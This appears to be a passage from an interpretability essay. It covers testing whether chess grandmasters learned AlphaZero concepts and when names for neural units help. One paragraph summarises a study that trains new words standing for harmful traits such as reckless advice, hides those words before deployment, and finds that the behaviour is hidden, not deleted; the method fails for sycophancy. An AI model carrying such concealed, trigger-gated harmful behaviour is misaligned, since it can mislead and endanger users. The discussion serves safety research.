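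General improvement should be taken seriously because student networks that trained on one concept's positions also got better at random positions. Schut and colleagues could separate this effect from learning the concept because they also trained students on random positions, but the human study had no such comparison.

Each grandmaster learned a different set of concepts, so a larger study could test everyone on puzzles from all the sets, before and after teaching. General improvement would raise all the scores, while learning a particular concept would raise scores most on that concept's puzzles. Another group could study AlphaZero's play in random positions for the same amount of time.

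Even a clear rise specific to one concept would leave some doubt about what the grandmasters had learned. A player can find AlphaZero's move by calculation or for a different strategic reason. Because every puzzle was an example of a concept, the test couldn't show whether the grandmasters would recognise when the concept didn't apply. Someone who had learned only to prefer surprising quiet moves might do well on the puzzles and badly on ordinary positions. Adding positions that look similar but require a different plan would test whether players can tell the difference.

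The results are better evidence that people can learn something from AlphaZero's choices than that they learned the 13 concepts the directions represent. They weaken the idea that a superhuman system's methods must be too hard for people to learn. But the learners were among the world's best chess players, and no equivalent group of experts exists for most models.

### When a name helps

A new name is most useful once people can recognise a concept reliably and need to refer to it often. The name "high-low frequency detector", for example, made it easier to compare units of this kind with those in other networks and with neurons in mice.

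An unfamiliar name such as sentiment_M can also help earlier, by discouraging people from assuming that a familiar word fits. Calling a latent "first letter b" can mislead readers if it also fires on a b inside a longer token. An unfamiliar label at least prompts them to ask what it covers.

A name can wrongly suggest that its examples share a single concept. Researchers could train a new word on a mixture of flattering answers and answers about trains, and gradient descent might well find an embedding that produces both. Successfully training a word is therefore no evidence that its examples belong together. Concept activation vectors have the same limitation, since one can be computed from random images.

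A new word can also give people control over a trait without helping them understand it. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained new words to stand for harmful traits, such as reckless advice about extreme sports. They then trained models on harmful examples labelled with these words, and removed the words before deployment so that users couldn't type them. When given an English request for reckless advice, one model gave misaligned answers to 0.1% of unrelated questions, compared with 32% when the training had used an English label. The method failed for sycophancy and harassment. They conclude that, where the method works, it hides the behaviour instead of deleting it. This may be useful for safety.

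However, their method could help with understanding because, besides asking for answers in the style of the new word, they trained the model to use the word itself and to say whether a given text shows the trait. If a word stood for a unit, researchers could compare the model's yes-or-no judgments on new texts with the unit's activations to measure precision and recall for the word, as they would for a description.

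The same test works for people. Several people could study examples that activate a unit, then independently sort new inputs, including near misses, by whether each should activate it. If their answers match one another's and the unit's actual activations, they have learned a concept that the name can stand for, even if none of them can define it. Otherwise, the name is no more informative to them than the unit's number.
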